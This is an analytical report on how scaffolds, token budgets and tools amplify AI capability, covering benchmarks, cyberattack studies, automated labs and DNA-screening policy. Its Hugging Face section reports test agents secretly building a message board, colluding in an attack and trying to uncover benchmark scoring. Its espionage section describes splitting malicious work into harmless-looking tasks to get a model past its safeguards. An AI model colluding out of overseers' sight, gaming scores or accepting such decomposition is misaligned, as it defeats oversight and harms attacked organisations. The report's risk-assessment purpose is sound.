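| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

Among the Anthropic models, the gap was smaller for stronger models on the easier questions, as the hypothesis predicted, but not on the harder ones. On those, Opus, the strongest of the three, scored 84% with the planner, actor and rater but only 56% with ReAct. Averaged over the models on Level 2, the planner, actor and rater made 9 tool calls per attempt and wrote about 3,100 tokens, compared with 22 calls and about 4,800 tokens for ReAct, so the higher score did not come from more inference.

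However, ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds. It had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. The other two had identical tools, and Opus did about equally well with either scaffold. Almost all of the 28-point gap is therefore between ReAct and scaffolds that differed from it in both structure and tools, and the tools may account for much of the gap.

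The size of the gap also depends on how Starace counted runs affected by a software error, which occurred only with the Anthropic models and mostly in the two more structured scaffolds. The table leaves these runs out. Counting them as failures lowers Opus's gap to 14 points on the harder questions and raises it to 13 on the easier ones.

Starace switched off reasoning in every model to control costs, which probably made separate planning more useful. The study is good evidence that a poor scaffold can hide much of a strong model's ability, but weaker evidence that stronger models gain more from complex scaffolds.

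### Open-ended work

Hu and colleagues found better evidence of that by testing the same ten Qwen and DeepSeek models on ProgramBench, where an agent recreates programs, and on GitTaskBench, where it uses an existing software project to achieve a practical goal. In bug fixing, OpenCode had tended to help the weaker models more than the stronger ones, but it did not do so on either of these benchmarks. On ProgramBench, only the latest models consistently did better with OpenCode than with the minimal loop.

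For the strongest model in each family, OpenCode's lead over the minimal loop depended heavily on the task:

| Model | Bug fixing (SWE-bench Pro) | Recreating programs (ProgramBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.67 points | 8.80 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.6 points | 7.34 points |

Bug fixing usually follows a set routine and changes a few files. Recreating a program can take tens of thousands of lines of code, so the agent benefits more from help with exploring, tracking its progress and checking its work. Hu and colleagues also point out that developers may have trained their models specifically on bug-fixing tasks, which have been popular for years. Reasoning was also off in these tests, so the leads may be smaller in normal use.

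A scaffold can still make a large difference to one of the strongest current models. GPT-6 Astra gained more than 35 points on the ARC-AGI-3 games with a change of scaffold. The total cost also fell by about a third, from $26,100 to $17,300, according to *AI竞争胜负手转向Harness* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu. OpenAI had already raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% by letting it keep its previous reasoning and compacting its history, according to McAteer. These changes let the models use abilities they already had, since a model trained to build on its own reasoning does badly in a scaffold that discards it.

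Results can also differ widely between scaffolds on everyday office and research tasks. In *EverydayBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna completed 32% of 77 tasks in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and between 13% and 22% in three others.

### What a search loop adds in theory

These results leave open whether training could eventually put everything a scaffold does into the weights. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* gives a mathematical reason why it might not, at least for a model of the same size that reasons only briefly.

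Suppose the task is to find out whether a parcel can get from Lisbon to Oslo on a network of one-way delivery routes. In each call, the model answers one question, such as whether there is a direct route from Lisbon to Paris, by looking it up in the list of routes. The scaffold keeps a list of the cities the parcel can reach and a second list, the frontier, of reachable cities whose onward routes it hasn't checked yet. It repeatedly takes a city off the frontier, asks the model whether that city has a direct route to every other city in turn, and adds any newly reachable city to both lists. It stops when it finds that the parcel can reach Oslo or when the frontier is empty.

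With N cities, this takes at most N² calls, or a million for 1,000 cities. Each call is easy, and the scaffold does the hard part, which is combining the answers. Without the scaffold, a model has to read the whole list of routes and work out the answer itself.

The proof compares three classes of problem:

- **AC⁰** contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers. For longer inputs, the circuit can have more gates, within limits, but not more layers. Looking up one route is in AC⁰.
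- **TC⁰** also allows gates that take a majority vote of their inputs. A transformer has a fixed number of layers too, and under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a TC⁰ circuit can do anything that one pass through a transformer can.
- **NL** contains the problems that a program can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to make lucky guesses. Route finding is in NL because the program can guess the next city at each step and only has to remember where it is.

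Route finding is also one of the hardest problems in NL, meaning that simple circuits can translate every other NL problem into it. If route finding were in TC⁰, every NL problem would be too. A widely believed conjecture holds that at least one NL problem is outside TC⁰. If the conjecture is true, route finding is also outside TC⁰, and no transformer with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of weights can solve it on every network in one pass.

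A short chain of thought doesn't change this. The proof covers chains whose length grows with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the input adds only a constant number of tokens. There are few enough possible chains of that length for a TC⁰ circuit to check all of them at once. With longer chains, the number of possibilities grows too fast and the proof no longer applies.

Current reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before answering, so the theorem doesn't rule out that they could solve such problems unaided. An agent that can run code could also write the search program itself. The theorem shows that a simple loop can let a model that answers quickly solve problems that training alone can't teach it to solve, but it doesn't show how often real tasks are like this.

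### Training a model to replace its scaffold

The same paper tested how a model without a scaffold could match one that had it. The researchers trained very small transformers, with about 680,000 weights, to match brackets and solve box-pushing puzzles. They then added search scaffolds and trained student models on records of the searches. Students of the same size still did worse than the scaffolded models, even with more data or longer training. The researchers also tried students with between 100,000 and 11.5 million weights, and the largest ones matched and eventually beat the smaller model with its scaffold.

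Longer reasoning also removed the scaffold's advantage. On arithmetic problems with 20 operations, models that had learned to write out only a few steps scored far lower alone than with a search scaffold. Accuracy without the scaffold rose sharply between 18 and 19 steps, and models that had learned to write out at least 19 steps did as well without the scaffold as with it.

The pattern was similar for a pretrained model, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition maths. A scaffold that made 85 calls and combined the solutions in a tree scored 43.6%. A student of the same size, answering in one pass, levelled off near 36%. Training more of the student's weights added only 2.2 points, but switching to a 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap.

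A model trained enough for its task may need a much larger scaffold to gain anything. The researchers tested QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained intensively to write olympiad proofs. It did not clearly improve with trees of up to seven calls, but it did with a tree of 40 calls.

To do without a scaffold what it now does with one, a model may therefore need to be larger, which takes more training compute, or to reason for longer, which takes more inference compute. Until a developer uses that extra compute, a scaffold can let a smaller model match a larger one.

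### Which tasks keep the gain

The absorption view fits bug fixing and similar coding tasks well. The work follows a familiar routine, tests show whether it succeeded, and developers have had years to train models on it. A strong model in a minimal loop now does about as well on these tasks as it does in a commercial product. On long, open-ended or unfamiliar tasks, complex scaffolds still help, though some do so only once the model is good enough to use them. The GAIA results fall in between, since the gap shrinks on easy questions but not consistently on hard ones.

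A task can move from one group to the other as developers train models on it and scaffold designs converge. Synopticon Research's *Harness Effect* (2026), a tally of public leaderboards, found that the median difference between two scaffolds with the same model ranged from 8 points on one web-browsing benchmark to 31 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Differences were largest on leaderboards that compared specialised scaffolds with generic ones, and smallest where designs had converged. A small difference may therefore mean that the scaffolds are equally good, not that the model no longer needs one.

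Nearly all of these comparisons were between two scaffolds, not between a scaffold and a bare model. As models improve, the advantage of a complex scaffold over a simple one shrinks, but the much larger gain from having any scaffold remains, and a minimal loop is enough to get it.

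## Gains in dangerous capability, with cyberattack as the main case

Scaffolds help much more with some tasks than others, so results on bug fixing or maths can't show how much they add to a dangerous ability. The best direct evidence concerns cyberattack, where researchers can run an attack on a simulated network and check whether it worked. Tests in biology and chemistry may need a laboratory.

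Many cyber tests use capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver has to find a piece of text (the flag) hidden in a practice system or file. Longer tests use cyber ranges, simulated networks where the attacker has to get through several machines to reach a goal.

### Improving an agent for less than $36

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examined how much an attacker could improve an agent with eight hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, at a cost of less than $36. The attacker could not use outside expertise or a stronger model. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, and was tested on 36 tasks from a contest for high-school students. With a single attempt of up to 20 rounds per task, it solved 58% of them on average.

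The researchers tried five methods: repeating the attempt, allowing more rounds, having the model revise its prompt after each failure, fine-tuning the model on its own successful runs, and having it redesign its scaffold with a method based on ADAS. Revising the prompt worked best, raising the share of tasks solved by more than 40% relative to the baseline, to over 80%. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the whole budget was at most 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or three millionths of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

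However, the baseline had one attempt at each task and the improved agent had many. After ten attempts with revised prompts, an average of 6.7 tasks remained unsolved, compared with 7.0 after ten plain retries. Almost all of the gain therefore came from trying again, which requires the attacker to run more inference.

Retrying is still useful to an attacker who can practise on a copy of the target, since it is usually obvious when an attack has worked. It helps much less against a live system that locks the attacker out after a few failures. Wei and colleagues looked at ways to improve a single attempt for use against such live systems. Extra rounds stopped helping after 40. Fine-tuning on just 33 successful runs improved results on new tasks and took about seven hours of chip time, including data collection and testing. The model also found better scaffolds for itself, but their scores varied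 a lot between versions.

Extra rounds helped the same model much less on harder tasks. Raising the limit from 10 to 30 rounds increased the average number of tasks solved in one attempt from about 5 to 7 out of 200 on a set of university contest tasks, and from 2 to 2.5 out of 40 on the Cybench benchmark.

### A purpose-built layer for attacking networks

A scaffold that contains expert knowledge can add far more. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tests a system in which the model chooses the next broad step of an attack and specialised programs carry it out. Other programs record what the system has learned about the network. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built the system to help organisations test their own defences.

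They tested it on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, with five attempts of up to 75 minutes on each. A system succeeded on a network if it reached an important target in at least one attempt. The baseline was the best existing system they found, in which the model writes its own commands and follows a prompt that a security expert helped write.

| System | Model | Networks with a success |
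|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 of 40 |
| Incalmo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 37 of 40 |
| Incalmo | Ten models, tested separately | 6 to 9 of 10 |
| Incalmo with small steps instead of broad ones | Ten models, tested separately | 0 of 10 |
| Incalmo with the model carrying out every step | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 of 3 |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because only the scaffold and tools differ. Both systems had the same time limit, so Incalmo did not do better by running for longer. Its success was often partial, and it reached every target in only 9 of the 40 networks. But it was fairly reliable and succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks. The baseline never reached more than 24% of the targets in any network.

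For this task, adding Incalmo mattered more than the size of the model. Singer and colleagues also compared small models using Incalmo with larger models from the same companies using the baseline. Between them, the small models succeeded on nine of ten networks and the larger ones on two. In one network, Claude Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo obtained the data from all 25 target databases, while the larger Sonnet 4 without it obtained a single file.

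The last two rows of the table suggest that much of the ability was in the expert-written code. Incalmo failed when the model had to plan in small steps, even though the model could still call a ready-made program for each one. It also failed when Sonnet 3.5 had to carry out every broad step itself, though it could succeed when Sonnet took over only one kind of step. But code alone wasn't enough. An established attack-simulation tool with more than 1,000 built-in actions and no language model made little progress on the networks where the researchers tried it.

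The most expensive Incalmo run used about 5.8 million tokens and cost around $15. Processing that many tokens with the 10¹¹-parameter model in the earlier example would take 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about one nine-millionth of its training compute.

These results probably overstate what Incalmo could do to a real organisation. The networks contained publicly known weaknesses and had no defenders. In an account of the early results, Anthropic also acknowledged that the researchers had built some of the tools with these test scenarios in mind, and that attacks on real networks would need new tools. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report from the think tank RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that agents are now too capable for such simple tests, and that realistic tests probably need defenders who can detect an attack and respond.

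One test used a live network of about 8,000 machines. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten human professionals, six existing agents and a new scaffold called ARTEMIS. ARTEMIS came second overall, with nine valid vulnerabilities, while existing scaffolds did worse than most of the people. Because the study ranked complete systems, it is weaker evidence about scaffolds than the Incalmo comparison, but it shows that a test with an off-the-shelf agent can miss a lot of capability.

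Anthropic describes another specialised scaffold, which Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built to recreate known attacks on a model of a water treatment plant. The laboratory estimated that the work took three hours, compared with several weeks for humans. This comparison doesn't show what the AI model could have done without the scaffold.

Newer models depend less on such layers. Anthropic reported in *AI Models on Realistic Cyber Ranges* (discussed in botwerks' *claude's getting better at evil*, 2026) that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of the test networks with only standard open-source tools, while earlier models had needed the custom toolkit. As with bug fixing, the model itself could now do some of what the scaffold had done.

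### Larger token budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has mostly kept the scaffold simple and varied the inference budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests with budgets of up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Recent models could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The average run at the full budget cost about $10.

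These budgets include reread text. A run this long usually needs a scaffold that compresses the history, and AISI could not say precisely how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model. But older models improved less with the same type of scaffold, so the ability to use a large budget must depend partly on the model.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared cyber tasks with other tasks, using a simple loop that compacts its history. On SWE-bench Pro, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points. Raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens on a set of medical questions added a similarly small amount. But on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. The threshold for "still improving" was generous, at only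 one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. The agents also learned whether each submitted answer was correct, which made it easier to keep searching.

A token budget can clearly affect what a single model achieves. AISI limits its standard cyber tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, acknowledges that the tests understate what models can do because of this limit and their simple scaffold. The six longest tasks would each take a human expert an estimated eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under the limit, and without the limit it solved the sixth every time too.

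AISI allows models up to 100 million tokens on its two cyber ranges. A late version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one range, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and the other in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the company network attack in 3 of 10. The networks were small and undefended, and the agents started with access to them, but the models still completed the attacks without a layer like Incalmo. For the model in the earlier example, 100 million tokens would take 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/500,000 of its training compute.

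The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that token use grew with task length across 289 software and cyber tasks. Tasks that take a person a minute needed thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks needed millions, and week-long tasks needed billions. Even a billion tokens takes negligible compute compared with training, so a test with a low token budget can miss an ability that an attacker could easily afford to use.

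AI companies also vary the number of attempts in their own tests. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 one, ten and thirty attempts at 37 of the Cybench tasks, and it beat the company's earlier models at every setting. These results don't measure the effect of the scaffold.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real operation that used a custom scaffold. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to the Chinese state and confirmed that a few of the intrusions succeeded.

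The group's scaffold divided the work among several Claude agents, kept track of progress over several days and combined the results. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human operator for two to ten minutes.

The group used mostly standard open-source security software, and its own programming went mainly into connecting these tools to the model. This suggests that the scaffold let a few people run many operations at once without further training of the model. The scaffold also affected which tasks the model would carry out, because each agent received a small task that looked legitimate by itself. The operators also claimed to be doing defensive testing.

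The model was also essential. It analysed the targets, wrote code and sorted through stolen data, and a weaker model might have done these tasks badly. Even Claude's output sometimes included invented findings or passwords that didn't work, so people had to check it. The system also used a lot of inference, with thousands of requests at the peak and several operations a second, but Anthropic gives no token total.

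Nobody ran the same campaign with ordinary Claude Code, a weaker model or fewer agents. The 80 to 90% figure describes how people and AI divided the work, not how much of the capability came from the scaffold. Some of the intrusions might have succeeded without the scaffold.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the incident for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, together with the safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cyber benchmark and meant to keep them separate. About 1,200 communicated through a message board they had set up without permission, and about 700 joined the attack. The main aim was to find out how the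 benchmark scored the agents' work, because many had tasks that could not be completed as intended.

OpenAI's scaffold let each agent act over a long period, but the agents organised this collaboration themselves. One became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Some of that information became available only after an agent had submitted its work, too late for that agent to use it. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

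That is a stronger case for teams of agents than most of the equal-budget tests provide, but it rests on a judgement made afterwards, without a comparison run. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and warned that it may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

The model probably mattered a great deal, since a different one in the same scaffold might never have looked for the other agents. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators describe as highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber safety filters switched off for the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found evidence that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour.

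Scale also mattered, because with so many agents running at once, some for several days, a discovery by one could quickly reach hundreds of others. The incident combined an unusual model, improvised orchestration and a very large amount of inference, and nobody has tested what would have happened with only one or two of these factors. Even that much inference may have used little compute compared with training. If each of the 1,200 agents had processed 100 million tokens with the 10¹¹-parameter model from the earlier example, they would have used 2.4 × 10²² FLOP in total, about 0.24% of the model's training compute.

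## Scientific tools and automated laboratories

Incalmo got much of its ability to attack networks from programs written by experts, and the model only had to choose between them. Scientific agents can rely even more heavily on outside tools. Suppose a researcher asks an agent for a molecule that blocks a particular enzyme. The agent can run a program that predicts the enzyme's shape, search a database for molecules that block similar enzymes, and have a laboratory make and test the ten best candidates. The language model has to choose sensible steps and understand the results, but it doesn't need to be able to do any of those three jobs itself.

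### Software, databases and laboratories

Specialised software works on data that the agent already has. A protein model learns patterns from known proteins and predicts the shape of a new one or proposes sequences that might do a certain job. A solver searches for values that meet a list of constraints, for example to make a timetable without clashes. A proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof, so a language model can write a thousand attempts and keep one that passes. Solvers and proof checkers only calculate, so in principle a language model with enough compute could do without them.

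A database holds facts that somebody has already collected, and a model has to look up any that are missing from its training data and don't follow from it. A laboratory can produce facts that nobody has collected yet.

ChemCrow, from 2023, is an early example of improving a language model with specialised software. Language models of the time often invented molecular structures and chemical names. According to *From intuition to AI*, a review of how software represents molecules, ChemCrow gave GPT-4 a set of expert-designed tools and solved chemistry tasks that GPT-4 could not solve alone. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reports that ChemCrow had 18 tools and that it planned and carried out selected syntheses. Human experts designed the workflow it followed.

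Newer systems combine software and laboratories. *An AI-Native Biofoundry for Autonomous Enzyme Engineering* describes one in which language-model agents run the process, the protein model ESM-2 helps choose changes to an enzyme, and robots make and test the new versions. Its developers say that non-experts can direct the whole cycle in ordinary language. If so, the user needs less expertise because others have built theirs into the software and the robots.

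### The first automated laboratories

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko et al., 2023) describes Coscientist, a system that used GPT-4 to search the web, read hardware manuals and write code for laboratory machines. Coscientist planned and ran a well-known type of reaction that uses palladium to join two carbon-based molecules. *Materials science in the era of large language models* notes that the experiment still needed manual intervention. People moved the sample plates by hand, but the system made the chemical decisions.

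A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, depended much less on a language model. It used calculations of which inorganic compounds should be stable, found recipes for similar compounds in published papers, and had robots mix and heat the powders. If X-ray measurements showed that a recipe had failed, the software chose another. People had built the system and chosen the targets. In 2023, its developers reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

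Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. They argued that its automated analysis was unreliable, and that many of the products were known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the predictions assumed. A-Lab's developers later published a correction. *LAP* (2026), a proposal for a standard way for agents to control laboratory instruments, gives A-Lab's result as 36 of 57 targets. In a loop like this, if a measurement is misread, the software will use wrong data to choose the next recipe.

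Automated laboratories don't need a language model. *LAP* describes a mobile robot in Liverpool that ran about 700 experiments in eight days and found a catalyst six times as efficient. Language models make such laboratories easier to direct and can bring in knowledge from the scientific literature, but people still have to build the instruments, robots and control software.

### One loop, from idea to measurement

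OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, built a much larger system around GPT-5 to reduce the cost of making a protein without living cells. The reaction needs DNA that encodes the protein, an extract of broken-up bacteria that contains the protein-making machinery, and a mixture of chemicals that supply energy and building blocks. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure how much each reaction has made.

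Smith, Wong and colleagues describe each round in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 began with a hypothesis, for example that cheaper raw materials could replace some of the expensive building blocks. To test it, the model wrote a file listing the ingredients and volumes for a plastic plate with 384 tiny wells. Each plate tested 78 mixtures in four wells each, and the other wells held controls and known amounts of the protein. A checking program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out, such as those that needed an ingredient that was not in stock.

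Ginkgo's software turned the approved file into instructions for the machines. Robotic arms and a track moved the plate between instruments, which added the ingredients, kept the plate warm for about 20 hours and measured the glow from each well. The software then converted the readings into protein concentrations and returned them to GPT-5, which used them to design more plates.

The team repeated this cycle six times over six months:

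| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 had only its own knowledge |
| 2 | 32 | Results from the first round |
| 3 | 64 | Some of the extra ingredients GPT-5 had asked for |
| 4 | 48 | Web access, a computer, fuller data, a paper on the best existing recipe, and better DNA and extract |
| 5 | 62 | No major change |
| 6 | 128 | Scoring of GPT-5's reasoning against criteria written by experts |

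The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the best published recipe ($698), and produced 27% more protein per litre. Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory had developed the earlier recipe, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

People did a lot of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot protocols, prepared and loaded the materials, bought the new ingredients and improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. When GPT-5's notes showed that identical wells were giving very different results, staff reformulated some of the solutions so the machines could dispense them more accurately. The $422 figure also comes from tests that people ran by hand in small tubes. In the robots' plates, the same mixture made only about a tenth as much protein, probably because the reactions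 got less oxygen.

Some of the saving had little to do with GPT-5's choices. DNA and extract made up more than 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe, and Ginkgo's standard workflow fixed the amounts of both, with a sixth less extract and about two fifths less DNA. At the prices in the paper, those reductions account for roughly 40 to 50% of the saving per gram, depending on whether one counts them before or after the increase in yield. Most of the rest came from the higher yield, to which GPT-5's mixtures and Ginkgo's better materials both contributed.

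The biggest improvement came in round four, when the team changed the tools, the data and the materials together, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Smith and colleagues also don't report a comparison in which an ordinary optimisation program chose the mixtures for the same robots. The study is therefore good evidence that a language model can run a long series of useful experiments within a prepared workflow, but weak evidence about how much the model added to the results.

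OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the improvement applies to only one protein and one reaction system. When the researchers tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, they detected nine, and only six reached fairly high concentrations.

### What a measurement adds

In the first three rounds, another language model acted as a senior scientist and scored GPT-5's designs before the robots tested them. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, so this extra reasoning did not clearly help to identify them.

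This is partly because the model lacked information. GPT-5 found, for example, that a cheaper substance could replace part of one building block, but similar replacements for two others failed. If everything in the model's weights and prompt is consistent both with a replacement working and with it ruining the reaction, the model can't tell which is true, however long it reasons, but a single experiment may settle the question.

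Scientists can sometimes replace an experiment with a calculation if they know the relevant laws and starting conditions well enough to simulate the result. Nobody can do that reliably for a bacterial extract containing thousands of interacting substances. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) similarly contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a computer can check a proposed solution almost for free. Each biomedical test is slow and expensive and may answer only part of the question.

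Reasoning still reduces the number of experiments needed. With 20 optional ingredients, each present or absent, there are about a million possible mixtures. At 78 mixtures per plate, testing all of them would take about 13,400 plates, or 14 years at 480 plates every six months. GPT-5 could skip most of these mixtures because it knew some biochemistry. Before seeing the Stanford paper, it proposed several of the ingredients that had made the Stanford recipe cheap.

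Protein design shows the same division of labour on a larger scale. Anthropic's Claude produced 318,000 designs in 64 hours, according to *AI Scientists「终极大考」* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 机器之心. After filtering, 211 went to a laboratory, and 17 met the target for binding to another molecule. More inference could have produced more designs or filtered them better, but only laboratory tests could confirm which ones worked.

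Experiments also take time that extra compute can't remove. If a reaction needs 20 hours, a laboratory can run at most about one round a day, even if the model designs the next plate in seconds. The laboratory can run more plates at once, but a round that builds on earlier results still has to wait for them.

### Broader laboratory work

The Ginkgo system ran many versions of one procedure. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that aims to handle more varied work with little human help. According to 网易科技's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), it has coordinated more than 20 types of instrument and completed over 11,000 experimental steps. Completing that many steps shows that the system can keep a complicated laboratory running, but not that its scientific decisions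 are as good as an expert's.

A team at the University of Toronto has also automated some of the work of setting up a laboratory. In DeepTech深科技's account of the "self-building" laboratory (2026), an AI system builds a digital copy of the laboratory and then completes a real chemistry experiment. People had to do most of this setup work in the Ginkgo experiment.

Most work is less independent than these examples. *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, a 2026 review, finds that most studies of language models in catalysis are still proofs of concept, with restricted tasks, carefully chosen tools and substantial human oversight.

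### What a FLOP count misses

Directing a laboratory can take very little compute. The Ginkgo team generated about twice as many designs as it needed because some failed the automatic check, which suggests around 960 designs for the 480 plates. If each had taken a million tokens on the 10¹¹-parameter model from the earlier example, the total would be about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/50,000 of that model's training compute. This count excludes the robots, chemicals and measurements that the experiment also needed.

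Specialised models can be trained with far less compute than the limits that laws set for general models. EvolutionaryScale put the training compute of ESM3, its 2024 protein model, at just over 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of the EU's threshold. A protein model can be useful at this scale because it doesn't have to learn languages, law or programming.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set two reporting thresholds to account for this difference. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the models were trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The lower threshold would have covered ESM3, but it would have been a crude test of danger, since two protein models can use the same amount of compute when only one is trained on data about dangerous viruses. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall,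 McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological security, treats general-purpose models, biological data, biological AI tools and DNA screening as separate areas of policy.

Even a well-chosen compute threshold for each model would not cover a system that combines models and laboratory tools. A language model, a protein model and a remote laboratory may belong to three different companies, and a customer can connect them with a scaffold after all three are in use.

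### Checking DNA orders

Regulators can inspect physical work in ways they can't inspect software, because a laboratory has premises and staff and needs deliveries of chemicals and biological material. Anyone can copy a protein model's weights if they are public, but turning a designed sequence into a real molecule usually requires buying synthetic DNA or a machine that makes it.

DNA synthesis screening takes advantage of this. A supplier compares the ordered sequence with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If the software flags an order, staff can ask what it is for, refuse it or report it to the authorities. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that companies began developing such checks voluntarily after researchers made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002.

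The United States tightened its synthetic DNA and RNA rules on November 5, 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out the main requirements. Anyone receiving federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

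The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. New machines bought under the policy will have to run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test the screening systems. Suppliers mostly certified themselves under the 2024 framework that this policy replaces, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The requirements take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027.

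The policy's biggest gap is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both covered and uncovered customers may decide to screen everyone, but the policy does not require a supplier that sells only to private customers to screen anyone. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole market. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter calling for such a law. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed the letter, as did leaders of DNA manufacturers.

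*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, describes other weaknesses that several biosecurity experts see in the new US policy on synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that customers could avoid the checks by splitting their orders. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy doesn't apply to synthesizers already in use, and that researchers can alter DNA without making it from scratch. NIST also has a lot to do in a short time, and its funding is uncertain.

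Biological models could make the screening less reliable, because they may design a protein that works like a known toxin but has a sequence different enough to pass a simple comparison. Google DeepMind has developed SynthID Bio, which could help by putting a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins, without damaging their function, so that a supplier can recognise where they came from. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes it as a proof of concept. The mark helps only if the designer used a model that adds it.

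Other countries are at different stages of adopting synthesis screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep selling in the United States. The European Commission has included screening in proposed biotechnology legislation, according to ARI (2026), a US advocacy group.

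### Checking a remote laboratory's customers

Cloud labs, which run experiments for remote customers, could carry out similar checks. Customers of Emerald Cloud Lab, for example, submit experiments through software, and the company's robots run them. Such a company could verify a customer's identity and employer, compare the requested materials and procedures with a list of warning signs, and have a biologist review anything unusual. It already receives detailed instructions for every experiment because the robots need them. Ginkgo's checking program did part of this job, but it tested experiments for feasibility rather than safety.

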